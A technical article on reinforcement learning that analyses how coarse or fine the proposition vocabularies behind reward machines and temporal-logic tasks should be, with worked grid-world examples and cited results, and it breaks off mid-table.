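# Granularity of proposition vocabularies for reward machines and temporal-logic tasks

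## Propositions, labels and what makes a vocabulary coarse or fine

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Somebody has to write the rule that sets the reward. For a task with several stages, such as fetching a key, opening a door and walking to a goal, the rule can be a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the stage the agent has reached and gives reward along the way. It can also be a temporal-logic formula, which specifies what must happen and in what order. Both use a short list of propositions, which are true-or-false statements about the environment such as "the agent holds the key" or "the door is open". Neither the machine nor the formula can refer to anything the list leaves out. The granularity of the list is the level of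 detail at which it describes the environment.

The usual description of granularity as a trade-off is partly right. A vocabulary that is too coarse merges different subgoals, while one that is too fine produces a large automaton and rewards so rare that a learning agent seldom receives one. But "coarse" and "fine" cover at least four different choices here, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the others.

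### From steps to labels

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a probability p(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ, which is at most 1 and multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent aims to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. A "step" is one triple (s, a, s′).

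A Markov reward for a step depends on that step alone. Many ordinary requests need rewards that also depend on earlier steps. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, give the examples of always closing a door after opening it and of providing coffee only after a request. Rewarding such behaviour requires a description of histories, and histories of raw states are unwieldy to describe.

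*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) defines a vocabulary as a set P of propositional symbols and a labelling function as a map L: S × A × S → 2^P, where 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. The labelling function takes a step and returns a label, the set of propositions true at that step, so it turns a history of steps into a sequence of labels called the trace. It may be a few lines of code, a trained classifier or a physical sensor. The reward depends on the environment through these labels, though the agent may still observe the full state when it chooses an action. The paper assumes that a suitable vocabulary exists and leaves its selection to the programmer.

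Papers define the labelling function differently, which can affect the number of possible labels. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), which introduced reward machines, the function takes only the state as input. In the longer *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), it takes the whole step. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) assigns exactly one symbol to each state, so n propositions yield at most n labels, whereas the usual definition allows 2^n. Under that convention, "red" and "circle" can never both hold in the same state, so a designer who needs to identify red circles must add a symbol for them.

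### The reward machine

In its simple form, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u0, F, δ, ρ⟩, where U is a finite set of machine states, u0 is the initial state, and F is a set of terminal states. The function δ: U × 2^P → U ∪ F maps the current machine state and a label to the next machine state, and ρ: U × 2^P → ℝ maps them to a reward. At each step, the labelling function produces a label σ, and the machine outputs the reward ρ(u, σ) and moves from u to δ(u, σ).

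Toro Icarte and colleagues also allow a more general machine, in which each state outputs a reward function of (s, a, s′) instead of a number. They need it for a simulated running robot that is penalized for large forces on its joints, which the labels don't include. Granularity would matter much less with these machines, since one with a single state can express any Markovian reward without using propositions. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls a reward machine "abstract" if its transitions and rewards depend only on labels. The machines discussed from here on are of that kind.

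A small example comes from Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, who had a language model write reward machines from descriptions of tasks. DoorKey is a grid world in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and get to a green goal square. The environment itself pays 1 at the goal and nothing before. The machine for it has four states, u0 to u3, and these are the transitions that change its state:

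| Proposition | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `has_key` | u0 | u1 | 0.2 |
| `not_has_key` | u1 | u0 | −0.2 |
| `is_door_in_env_open` | u1 | u2 | 0.3 |
| `at_goal` | u2 | u3 | 1.0 |

In every other case, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. Four short Python functions assign the labels. `has_key` is true when the agent carries an object of type "key", and `not_has_key` is its negation. `is_door_in_env_open` is true if any door anywhere in the grid is open, and `at_goal` is true if the agent stands on a goal square.

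Suppose the agent picks up the key, drops it, picks it up again, opens the door and walks to the goal. The machine passes through u0, u1, u0, u1, u2 and u3, and gives rewards of 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. These sum to 1.5 before discounting, the same total as if the agent had never dropped the key. The training procedure adds these rewards to the environment's own reward. They don't depend on where the agent is (unless it is on the goal square), which way it faces, how far it is from the key, or what colour the key is.

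### Formulas, and why the agent needs the machine state

A temporal-logic formula can also be compiled into the same kind of automaton. Linear temporal logic adds to "and", "or" and "not" a few operators about time, including ◇, "eventually", and □, "always". With shortened names, the order of events in DoorKey is ◇(key ∧ ◇(door ∧ ◇goal)), which means that at some step the agent has the key, at that step or a later one the door is open, and at that step or a later one the agent is at the goal. The formula is either true or false of each finite trace, and a compiler can build an automaton that accepts exactly the traces of which it is true. Brafman and colleagues describe the procedure for a related, more expressive logic. The compiler starts with a nondeterministic automaton whose states are sets of subformulas, the conditions that the rest of the trace still has to meet. Each label settles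 some of these conditions and carries others forward. A standard construction makes the automaton deterministic, and minimisation then merges states that accept exactly the same continuations of the trace. In the worst case the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the formula's, though it seldom does. Camacho and colleagues turn the automaton into a reward machine by attaching a reward to reaching an accepting state. Because a single formula is only true or false of a trace, the 0.2 for the key and the 0.3 for the door would each need a separate formula with its own reward.

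However the automaton was obtained, the agent has to know which state it is in. In the office world of Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the office if it has already been to the coffee machine, and 0 otherwise. A policy π(a|s) that reads only the robot's position must act the same way whether or not the robot has the coffee. A policy π(a|s, u) also reads the machine state u, so it can distinguish the two cases. The reward is Markovian again over the pairs (s, u) in S × U, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. In DoorKey, the machine state can almost be read off the grid, because the grid shows whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The machine state serves as memory when a completed subgoal leaves no visible mark.

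### Granularity as a partition

In the model of Brafman and colleagues, an environment state is an assignment of truth values to the propositions, so a label keeps all the information in the state. Granularity becomes an issue when states are something else, such as images or positions, and a separate labelling function extracts a few facts from them.

A vocabulary P and its labelling function partition the possible steps into groups that share a label. A vocabulary Q is finer than P, and P coarser than Q, if Q gives different labels to every pair of steps that P separates and to at least one more pair. Q's groups are then formed by splitting one or more of P's groups. Equivalently, some function recovers every step's P-label from its Q-label, but no function does the reverse.

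Any reward machine over P can be converted to one over the finer vocabulary Q, with the same machine states, by replacing δ(u, σ) with δ(u, f(σ)) and changing ρ in the same way. Refining a vocabulary therefore never makes a task inexpressible. The ordering is only partial. If one vocabulary records the colour of the object under the agent and another records its shape, neither is finer, because each separates steps that the other merges.

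Nor does the number of propositions measure granularity. The DoorKey machine uses four, which allow 2^4 = 16 label sets, but `not_has_key` is the negation of `has_key`. Remove it and at most eight label sets remain, with every distinction intact. (The machine would then test for the absence of `has_key`.)

The groups also depend on what the environment contains. UnlockToUnlock, a related task, has a yellow key and a red key, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues give labelling functions for it that test the key's colour as well as its type. The plain `has_key` would not distinguish between the two keys. DoorKey has only one key, so testing its colour would not split any group.

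One vocabulary can be finer or coarser than another regardless of the task, but whether a vocabulary is too coarse depends on the task. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives an example in which a robot must bring either coffee or water to an office, and a faulty sensor at one location reports coffee where there is water. A reward machine over the reported labels still gives the correct reward because the task accepts either drink. If the task accepted only coffee, the reward machine would fail because the labels don't distinguish the water at that location from coffee.

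### Four choices under one word

The definition above captures which distinctions a vocabulary draws. A designer also decides how to factorise those distinctions among propositions, how many milestones to name, and whether a proposition marks a lasting condition or a momentary event. People use "coarse" and "fine" to describe all four choices.

Factorisation is the easiest to confuse with distinctions, and GeoGrid, a test environment of Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, is small enough to show the difference completely. It is a grid of 8 × 8 cells with six objects, a circle and a triangle in each of red, green and blue. The vocabulary has five propositions: the agent stands on a red object, on a green one, on a blue one, on a circle, on a triangle. An alternative would be six propositions, one for each object. Five propositions allow 2^5 = 32 label sets and six allow 64, so the object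 vocabulary looks twice as fine. But the agent stands on one cell at a time, and on at most one object, and only seven labels can occur under either scheme:

| The agent stands on | Colour and shape propositions | Object propositions |
|---|---|---|
| an empty cell | none | none |
| the red circle | red, circle | red-circle |
| the red triangle | red, triangle | red-triangle |
| the green circle | green, circle | green-circle |
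| the green triangle | green, triangle | green-triangle |
| the blue circle | blue, circle | blue-circle |
| the blue triangle | blue, triangle | blue-triangle |

The seven groups of steps are the same in both columns. The labels on the left correspond one-to-one with those on the right, so a reward machine over either vocabulary can be converted into one over the other with the same machine states. Three propositions would be enough to distinguish the seven groups, since they give 2^3 = 8 label sets, but it would be hard to find sensible names for them.

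Factorisation still affects how simply a task can be written. One GeoGrid task is to go to a red object, then a blue one, then a green one, while always avoiding triangles. With colour and shape propositions, the prohibition needs only "triangle". With object propositions, it needs a separate proposition for each of the three triangles, and "a red object" becomes "the red circle or the red triangle". Object propositions are simpler for tasks about particular objects, such as "the red triangle, then the green triangle".

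The choice of vocabulary also affects whether labelling errors can be detected. Every possible label in the middle column contains either no proposition or exactly two, a colour and a shape, so a mistake about any single proposition produces an impossible label, such as red with no shape. Under the object vocabulary, a missed red circle gives the same label as an empty cell. Parac and Ardon make use of this redundancy. Their method tracks a probability for each machine state instead of a single state, and it can take into account that a shape never occurs without a colour. With artificial label noise at a flip rate of 2 per cent, their agents kept success rates of 0.79 and 0.85 on two GeoGrid tasks, against 0.55 and 0.70 for agents whose machine treated every label as correct. The tracking also uses the structure of the reward machine, so these figures do not isolate the effect of factorisation,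 but they do suggest that impossible labels can be useful.

A milestone is an intermediate proposition that moves the machine forward, and may earn reward, when it is first true. The proposition `at_goal` is enough to express the DoorKey environment's own reward, since a machine with an initial and a terminal state could give a reward of 1 on arrival. The key and the door are in the machine for guidance. The designer can remove both milestones without changing the vocabulary or its distinctions by merging u0, u1 and u2 and giving no reward until the goal. Conversely, in a version of DoorKey with several keys, propositions for their colours would refine the vocabulary but add no milestone unless a transition used them.

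The last choice is whether a proposition marks a lasting condition or a momentary event. `has_key` marks a lasting condition, true at every step on which the agent carries the key. In MiniWorld-Pickup, a three-dimensional environment that Parac and Ardon also use, the propositions mark momentary events. For example, "a red object was just picked up" is true on the step of the pickup and false on the next. A labelling function that reads only the current state cannot in general detect such an event, which is one reason Camacho and colleagues let theirs read the whole step. Propositions can also depend on actions. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) has a mining task with a proposition that is true when the robot performs a "dig" action in a gold square, but not when it only stands there.

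Propositions for lasting conditions are neither finer nor coarser than propositions for events. "Holds the key" separates walking with the key from walking without it, while "just picked up the key" merges the two. The pickup event separates the moment of picking up the key from the walking that follows, which the lasting condition merges. Over whole traces much of the difference disappears, because an automaton can record that an event happened or detect that a condition changed, but only if the vocabulary has the events it needs. With "picked up" but no "dropped", the DoorKey machine's transition from u1 back to u0 could not be written. A proposition's name does not reliably show whether it is an event or a condition. `got_y_key`, in the UnlockToUnlock machine, sounds like an event, but its code returns true for as long as the agent carries the yellow key.

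### The usual tradeoff as separate claims

With these four choices apart, the familiar warning about coarse and fine vocabularies breaks up into claims that may hold or fail independently:

1. A coarse vocabulary merges subgoals that the task must tell apart, and then no reward machine over it, however large, can pay the right reward. A vocabulary that escapes this failure is reward-sufficient: its traces determine every reward. The claim concerns distinctions, and factorisation has no bearing on it.
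2. A vocabulary fine enough for the reward is fine enough for the agent. This is the tacit companion of the first claim. It amounts to saying that a reward-sufficient vocabulary is also decision-sufficient, that is, that it keeps all the information needed to act optimally. An agent that observes the full state as well as the machine state has other sources of information, and one that depends on the labels may have none.
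3. A finer vocabulary inflates the automaton. The definition already restricts this one, since a machine for the coarser vocabulary carries over to the finer with no additional machine states. If automata do grow, the cause must lie in the number of labels, in the extra things a designer chooses to track, or in the method that constructs the machine.
4. A finer vocabulary starves the reward. A narrower proposition is true less often, so a reward that waits for "holds the yellow key" may arrive later than one that waits for "holds a key". Additional milestones work in the opposite direction and bring reward earlier. The instructions that Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave their language model for DoorKey ask for a denser reward and for the fewest possible machine states in the same breath.
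5. Somewhere between too coarse and too fine lies a right level of detail, which a designer, a language model or a learning algorithm could find by some rule. If the four choices pull in different directions, a single scale with a best point on it may not exist.

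## When the propositions are too coarse to express the reward

A reward machine is deterministic, so two histories with the same trace take it through the same machine states and produce the same rewards. A vocabulary is therefore reward-sufficient when any two possible histories with the same trace have the same rewards.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, state this as a condition on the labelling function. It must preserve enough of a history for the trace to determine the reward, whether the episode has ended, and whether it ended in success. Their formula for the reward is r(h) = r(λ, s), where h is the history, λ is its trace and s is the environment state it ends in. This is slightly looser than the definition above, because the reward can depend on s as well as the trace, and a machine that reads only labels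 has no access to s. For a task that gives a reward of 1 for standing on a certain square, the looser condition requires no propositions, but a reward machine needs one that is true on that square. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, list it as a drawback that reward machines cannot express even a Markovian reward without a suitable label.

Two histories with the same trace but different rewards prove that a vocabulary is too coarse. If they also end in the same environment state, they violate the looser condition too. A program can search for such a pair when the environment is finite and the designer can write the correct reward as a machine that reads raw steps. The program runs two copies of the environment, each paired with a copy of the correct machine. It extends both histories by any two steps that share a label, and stops when the machines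 give different rewards. With |S| environment states and n machine states, the pair of copies has at most (|S| · n)² configurations, so the search always ends.

Passing the test does not guarantee that a finite reward machine exists. As Parac and Ardon note, reward machines cannot express tasks that require counting. Suppose an agent earns a reward whenever it has visited red and blue objects equally often. The colours in the trace determine the reward, but the machine needs a separate state for every possible difference between the two counts. A finer vocabulary would not help, because the machine would still have to count even if every step had its own label.

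### Two visits to one red object

A small example uses GeoGrid, the 8 × 8 grid with a circle and a triangle in each of three colours. The task is to visit both red objects, with a reward of 1 on the step that completes the pair, and the vocabulary contains only the three colour propositions. The agent starts in the single empty cell between the red circle and the red triangle.

| Step | First history | Second history | Label in both |
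|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty cell | empty cell | none |
| 1 | red triangle | red circle | red |
| 2 | empty cell | empty cell | none |
| 3 | red circle | red circle | red |
| Correct reward at step 3 | 1 | 0 | |

The traces are identical and both histories end on the red circle, so the vocabulary is too coarse. A designer who wrote a reward machine anyway would probably have it give the reward on the second visit to something red. An agent trained with that machine has no reason to look for the other object, because it can step off the first one and back on in two moves, no matter how far away the other is. Adding the proposition "circle" solves the problem, since the red circle then has the label {red, circle} and the red triangle only {red}.

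Whether the colours are enough also depends on how the agent can move. On a grid, a walk that returns to its starting cell has an even number of moves. If the two red objects were an odd number of moves apart and the agent had to change cells at every step, an odd number of steps between two red labels would mean that it had visited both. A machine with four states could track whether the number of steps since the first red label was odd or even, and give the correct reward from colours alone. It would fail if the agent could stay in place, for instance by walking into a wall.

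### Labels that are wrong, and labels that merge

Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, study an agent that must learn a reward machine while its sensors give it inaccurate information about where things are. A labelling function that makes the same mistake in the same place every time is still a labelling function, but it partitions the steps differently, so their examples also illustrate granularity.

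Their main example is an office of ten cells in two rows of five. The robot earns 1 if it brings coffee to the office without entering a cell that has an obstacle. Writing s₁₂ for the second cell of the first row, these are the true labels and the robot's estimates:

| Cell | True label | Estimated label |
|---|---|---|
| s₁₂ | coffee | coffee, obstacle |
| s₁₄ | none | office |
| s₂₂ | obstacle | coffee |
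| s₂₃ | obstacle | office, obstacle |
| s₂₄ | office | office |

The other five cells are empty under both labellings. A robot that walks through s₁₁, s₁₂, s₁₃, s₁₄ and s₂₄ completes the task and earns a reward of 1. Under the estimated labels, however, the task's machine reads an obstacle at s₁₂, enters its failure state and gives no reward.

Verginis and colleagues make the stronger claim that no reward machine fits these labels. Two walks with the same trace prove this if the robot can stay in place. A second robot could take the same walk but stay at s₁₄ on the last step. Both robots would then produce the same trace, ending in two "office" labels, but only the first would have reached the real office. The claim would be false if the robot had to change cells at every step. Starting from s₁₁, it could be at s₁₄ only after an odd number of moves and at s₂₄ only after an even number, so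 a machine that tracked whether the number of moves was odd or even could distinguish the two cells.

Four of the estimated labels are wrong, but a new reward machine could compensate for all of them except the one at s₁₄. The cells s₁₂, s₂₂ and s₂₃ each have a label that no other cell has, so the new machine could treat {coffee, obstacle} as the coffee machine and the labels of s₂₂ and s₂₃ as obstacles. The error at s₁₄ cannot be fixed this way because it gives an empty cell and the office the same label.

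A single labelling error can be enough to give two walks the same trace but different rewards. In another of the paper's examples, every label is correct except for a false obstacle at s₁₄. The walk s₁₁, s₁₂, s₁₃, s₁₄, s₂₄ then has the trace none, coffee, none, obstacle, office, and earns 1. The walk s₁₁, s₁₂, s₁₃, s₂₃, s₂₄ has the same trace but earns nothing, because s₂₃ contains a real obstacle. (The paper compares the first walk with one through both s₂₂ and s₂₃, and those traces match only if one ignores empty and repeated labels.) Neither walk here requires the robot to stay in place.

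By contrast, mistaking water for coffee is harmless when the task accepts either drink, because the task never rewards the merged steps differently.

### Searching for a machine that does not exist

An algorithm that learns its reward machine from experience may not detect that its labels are insufficient. Verginis and colleagues build on a procedure from *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019). The agent trains with a provisional machine. When an episode's rewards differ from the machine's, the agent stores the episode's labels and rewards as a counterexample, then searches for the smallest machine that reproduces every counterexample so far. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the procedure gives a solver a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some machine with k states fits, and it stops at the first k with a solution.

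If two stored episodes have the same trace but different rewards, no k works and the search never ends. Without such a pair, some machine always fits, because a large enough machine can memorise the stored episodes by giving every prefix of a trace its own state. That machine may still mispredict the next episode, and each new failure can force a larger one. Verginis and colleagues warn that the procedure may therefore build arbitrarily large machines. Their remedy is to limit the number of machine states and stored episodes, and to fall back on the last machine that fitted. The designer then has to guess an upper limit for the size of the correct machine. Comparing the stored traces before starting the solver would reveal any identical traces with different rewards, and a learning algorithm could respond by adding a proposition instead of machine states.

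They tested their method on floor plans of houses, with a limit of four machine states and 20 stored traces. The first task was to go to a bedroom or an office and then to the kitchen. In four versions of the experiment, the agent corrected its labels using sensor readings, and it inferred a machine on all 75 test plans. In a fifth version, the labels were random and never corrected. The researchers dropped 12 plans from this version because inference took unreasonably long. On the other 63, the median reward reached 1 after 189,900 training steps, compared with 40,100 to 48,900 in the versions with corrections. On a harder task, which required the agent to avoid certain rooms, the agent never inferred a machine from the uncorrected labels.

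These results show that bad labels are harmful, but not how much of the harm comes from merged steps. Random labels can also make the correct machine larger, and in this implementation inference was already too slow for machines with more than seven states. A search could therefore run out of time either because the machine is large or because there isn't one. The corrections helped because the true labels were sufficient for the task, but better sensing cannot help when the vocabulary has no proposition for a distinction the task requires.

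### The coarsest vocabulary that suffices

The same reasoning gives the coarsest reward-sufficient vocabulary. Suppose for now that every sequence of steps is possible. Call two steps x and y exchangeable if replacing one with the other, anywhere in any history, does not change the reward at that step or any later step. That is, R(αxβ) = R(αyβ) for all sequences of steps α and β, where R gives the full sequence of rewards.

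If x is exchangeable with y, and y with z, then x is exchangeable with z, because R(αxβ) = R(αyβ) = R(αzβ). Exchangeability therefore sorts the steps into separate groups. Give each group its own label. Two facts make this the best possible answer:

1. The labels are sufficient. Take two histories with the same trace and turn one into the other by replacing one step at a time. Every replacement swaps exchangeable steps, so the rewards stay the same throughout.
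2. No sufficient vocabulary merges any of the groups. If a sufficient vocabulary gives x and y the same label, then αxβ and αyβ always have the same trace and so the same rewards, which makes x and y exchangeable.

Every other reward-sufficient vocabulary is therefore finer than this one, and the coarsest is unique apart from its names and factorisation.

A designer who already has a machine over a fine vocabulary can apply the test by reading its transition table. If the machine has no redundant states, two labels are exchangeable exactly when they lead to the same next state and the same reward from every machine state. For the task of visiting both red objects, the correct machine has four states:

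| Objects visited so far | On the red circle | On the red triangle | Anywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | go to "circle only" | go to "triangle only" | stay |
| circle only | stay | go to "both", reward 1 | stay |
| triangle only | go to "both", reward 1 | stay | stay |
| both | stay | stay | stay |

The last column covers five of GeoGrid's seven groups of steps: the empty cells and the four green and blue objects. The coarsest sufficient vocabulary therefore has three labels, and the two propositions "on the red circle" and "on the red triangle" are enough to distinguish them.

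A different task on the same grid, visiting red, blue and green objects in that order while avoiding triangles, needs five labels: one for each circle, one for all three triangles, and one for the empty cells. Neither task's coarsest vocabulary is finer than the other's, because only the task of visiting both red objects needs to distinguish the red triangle from the blue one, and only the task with forbidden triangles needs to distinguish the blue circle from the green one. A vocabulary that serves both tasks needs six labels, with only the blue and green triangles sharing one.

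Krug and Neider describe this practical difficulty. A labelling function has to be general enough for many tasks and specific enough for each, so the designer must either keep extending it or anticipate every task from the start. They remove the need for a labelling function by letting the machine's transitions test the environment state directly, using formulas of linear arithmetic. In one version of their learning method, the user supplies the list of allowed formulas. That list can also be too coarse, because the machine cannot distinguish two states that satisfy exactly the same formulas.

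Replacing one symbol with another at a single step can change the reward even when swapping the two throughout does not. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, use a grid with five symbols: pickaxe, door, lava, gem and "empty-cell". The agent must visit a pickaxe, a door and a lava cell in any order. The task ignores gems and empty cells, so those two symbols are exchangeable and four labels would be enough. The pickaxe and the lava are not exchangeable, because replacing the agent's only visit to the lava with a second visit to the pickaxe leaves the task unfinished. But swapping every pickaxe with every lava cell would change no reward, so an agent that must learn what the symbols mean from rewards alone cannot tell which of the two is which. Umili and colleagues call a wrong interpretation that fits all the data a reasoning shortcut. Such a shortcut can exist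 even when the vocabulary is fine enough to express the reward.

### When some histories cannot happen

The assumption that every sequence of steps is possible never holds exactly, if only because each step has to begin where the previous one ended. Merging exchangeable labels is still safe, since the machine gives the same rewards as before. But other merges may also be safe, in which case there may be more than one coarsest safe vocabulary.

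Suppose a robot starts each episode in either the kitchen or the garage, and its labels show which. In the kitchen it picks up either a cup, for a reward of 1, or a plate, for a reward of 0. In the garage there is only a hammer, for a reward of 0.5. Two steps are compatible if replacing one with the other never turns a possible history into another possible history with different rewards. The cup and the plate are incompatible, because both can follow a start in the kitchen and they give different rewards. The hammer is compatible with both, because the robot never finds a hammer in the kitchen, or a cup or plate in the garage.

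Compatibility is therefore not transitive. The cup is compatible with the hammer and the hammer with the plate, but the cup is not compatible with the plate. Two labels are enough for the three objects, and the hammer can share a label with either the cup or the plate. The machine gives the right reward under both assignments because it has recorded the room. Neither assignment is finer than the other, and the reward gives no reason to prefer one.

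Two merges can also be safe individually but unsafe together. If each object has its own label, the labels for the two rooms can be merged, since the object alone determines the reward. Merging the hammer with the cup is safe if the labels still separate the rooms. With both merges, "start, then pick up a cup" and "start, then pick up a hammer" have the same trace but different rewards. A designer who checks pairs of steps one at a time will miss this, so the final vocabulary has to pass the same-trace test as a whole.

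Reward machines have a similar freedom. Xu and colleagues point out that several machines can encode the same reward function, because they may differ on sequences of labels that the environment never produces. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, both the labels and the machine can vary, because the method learns them together from an expert's actions, without reward data. If the expert acts differently in the same environment state after two different histories, those histories must lead to different machine states, so the labels have to distinguish them. Many combinations of labels and machine can satisfy these constraints, and the method looks for one with the fewest machine states. The paper also proves that if the machine has at most u states, any solution that fits the constraints from histories of up to |S| · u² states also fits those from all longer histories.

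### A reward only at the goal

In DoorKey, the single proposition `at_goal` is sufficient to express the environment's own reward. Under the exchange test, picking up the key, opening the door and walking into a corner are equivalent, because none of them changes the reward the agent gets for reaching the goal.

If the designer adds the rewards of 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door, the reward function changes and the vocabulary must include the key and the door. But the designer has to decide that those steps deserve a reward before the test can require propositions for them, because reward sufficiency takes the reward as given and does not measure progress towards it. When only the goal is rewarded, a machine over `at_goal` alone predicts every reward without holding any useful memory of what the agent has done. It also adds nothing to the environment's reward signal, so an agent that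 explores at random still receives no reward until it has found the key, opened the door and reached the goal.

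## When the reward is expressible but the agent still cannot decide well

A reward machine can give the right reward at every step and still leave the agent without the information it needs to choose an action. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the cookie domain. A hallway connects an orange, a blue and a green room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. When it presses a button in the orange room, a cookie appears at random in the blue or green room. Eating the cookie earns a reward of 1, and the agent can then press the button again. Pressing the button before eating the cookie removes it and places a new one at random.

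The vocabulary has seven propositions. Four give the agent's location, which is the hallway or one of the rooms. The others are true when a cookie is in the same room, when the agent has just pressed the button, and when it has just eaten a cookie. Toro Icarte and colleagues compare three machines over this vocabulary, all of which give the same rewards:

| Number of states | What the states record | Best available policy |
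|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | the same behaviour in the hallway before and after pressing the button |
| 3 | whether to press the button, try the blue room or go to the green room | optimal |
| 4 | whether there is no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the green room, or a cookie in the blue room | optimal |

The one-state machine gives a reward of 1 whenever "just ate a cookie" is true, so it predicts every reward. But an agent in the hallway cannot tell from the machine's single state whether it has pressed the button or already found the blue room empty. Xu and colleagues' procedure looks for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards, so it would stop at this one.

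A machine is decision-sufficient if an agent that sees only its current observation and the machine state can expect as much reward as an agent that remembers its whole history. A vocabulary is decision-sufficient if some machine over it is. In the cookie domain, the seven propositions are decision-sufficient but the one-state machine is not, so the problem is the choice of machine. The coarsest reward-sufficient vocabulary, however, contains only "just ate a cookie", and a machine over it can record at most the number of steps between cookies. That could guide an agent that followed a fixed schedule of moves, but after one failed move the schedule would no longer match the agent's position.

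### Perfect reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues call a reward machine perfect if it helps to predict the next observation as well as the next reward. For every history that any policy can produce, it must satisfy

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ),

where o is an observation, a an action, r a reward and u a machine state. Once the agent knows its observation and the machine state, the rest of the history adds nothing to its predictions. The pairs (o, u) then behave like the states of an ordinary Markov decision process, and the paper proves that a policy that is optimal over these pairs is optimal for the original problem.

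A reward machine does not have to be perfect for the agent to decide well. The three-state machine, unlike the four-state one, is not perfect, because it has no separate state for when the agent knows the cookie is in the blue room. This does not affect the agent's decisions, since it would try the blue room first anyway.

A perfect reward machine can also require a finer vocabulary than an optimal policy needs. Suppose the designer removes the proposition "a cookie is in this room". One agent presses the button, sees a cookie in the blue room and leaves without eating it. Another presses the button, finds the blue room empty and leaves. Their traces can be identical, but only the second will find a cookie in the green room, so no machine over the remaining six propositions is perfect. A three-state machine can still support an optimal policy by moving to its "green room" state as soon as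 the agent enters the blue room. The agent then eats the cookie if it sees one and otherwise goes on to the green room.

A perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states, where a belief state is a probability distribution over the possible environment states. The proof gives the machine one state for each belief state and uses a vocabulary that records every action and observation. It does not show that a perfect machine exists for a coarser vocabulary that a designer has already chosen.

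Some environments have no perfect machine over any vocabulary. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) give an example with a hidden coin in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. Each peek reports the correct side with probability q, where 1/2 < q < 1. A guess ends the episode and earns 1 if it is right. After k peeks that all report heads, the probability of heads is qᵏ / (qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ), which rises with k, so a machine that predicts the reward needs a new state for each additional peek.

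A finite machine is still enough for good decisions if the discount factor γ is below 1. Another peek delays the reward by a step, so an agent that peeks again can expect a discounted reward of at most γ. Once its confidence reaches γ, it should guess. With q = 0.8 and γ = 0.95, the agent should guess by the time one side leads by three reports, when its confidence is about 0.985, so the machine only needs to track the lead up to three.

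Searching for a perfect machine directly would mean training a model to predict observations, which may be images, for every candidate. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead score each machine by how well it narrows down the next label. The designer supplies the vocabulary, a labelling function and a maximum number of machine states, and the agent records its experience while exploring. The search then minimises the sum, over all recorded steps, of

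log |N(u, σ)|,

where N(u, σ) is the set of labels that ever followed label σ while the machine was in state u.

In the cookie domain, six labels can follow "hallway": the hallway again, the orange room, and the blue and green rooms with or without a cookie. The one-state machine therefore scores log 6, about 1.79, on every hallway step. When the four-state machine records that the cookie is in the green room, only four labels can follow, and the score falls to log 4, about 1.39. The score is also log 4 when there is no cookie and when the agent knows the cookie is in the blue room.

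With unlimited experience from an agent that keeps trying every action, any perfect machine within the size limit minimises this sum. An imperfect machine can also minimise it, because the sum depends on which labels are possible but not on how likely they are. A machine may also merge two situations that differ only in something the vocabulary leaves out, and the sum will not reflect the loss. In the tests, local search with restarts found better machines than the other solvers. Agents that learned a machine and a policy together outperformed several deep-learning agents with recurrent memory in three partially observable environments.

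### Rewards that do not depend on what the agent must remember

Malegaonkar and colleagues classify rewards by the gap between predicting rewards and remembering the past. They call a reward structurally dense if at least one machine over the agent's observations reproduces the expected return of every policy, and every machine that does so is perfect. A reward is structurally sparse if no machine reproduces those returns, or if some imperfect machine does. Neither definition depends on how often the reward arrives.

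The main example is MysteryPath, a grid with an invisible path from the start to the goal. The agent sees its position and the goal. If it steps off the path, it goes back to the start, and the path stays the same throughout the episode. A reward machine with one non-terminal state reproduces the return by giving a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal, but it records nothing about the path.

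The proof that this machine is not perfect uses a version with a single choice. A trap lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and after a fall the agent sees the same thing in either case. Going left next leads to another fall if the agent fell on the left, but to the goal if it fell on the right. A one-state machine cannot distinguish these two histories. Adding the propositions "fell on the left" and "fell on the right", with a machine state for each, would be enough to distinguish them.

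The experiments used five kinds of neural network with a memory and one without. None of the networks received a machine state, so each had to learn for itself what to remember. Each combination had ten training runs of 20 million steps. These are the average success rates under three reward schemes, and under the goal reward with an exploration bonus called E3B, which pays the agent for observations unlike those it has already had in the episode:

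| Network | Goal only | Goal and progress along the path | Goal and returns to known squares | Goal only, with E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
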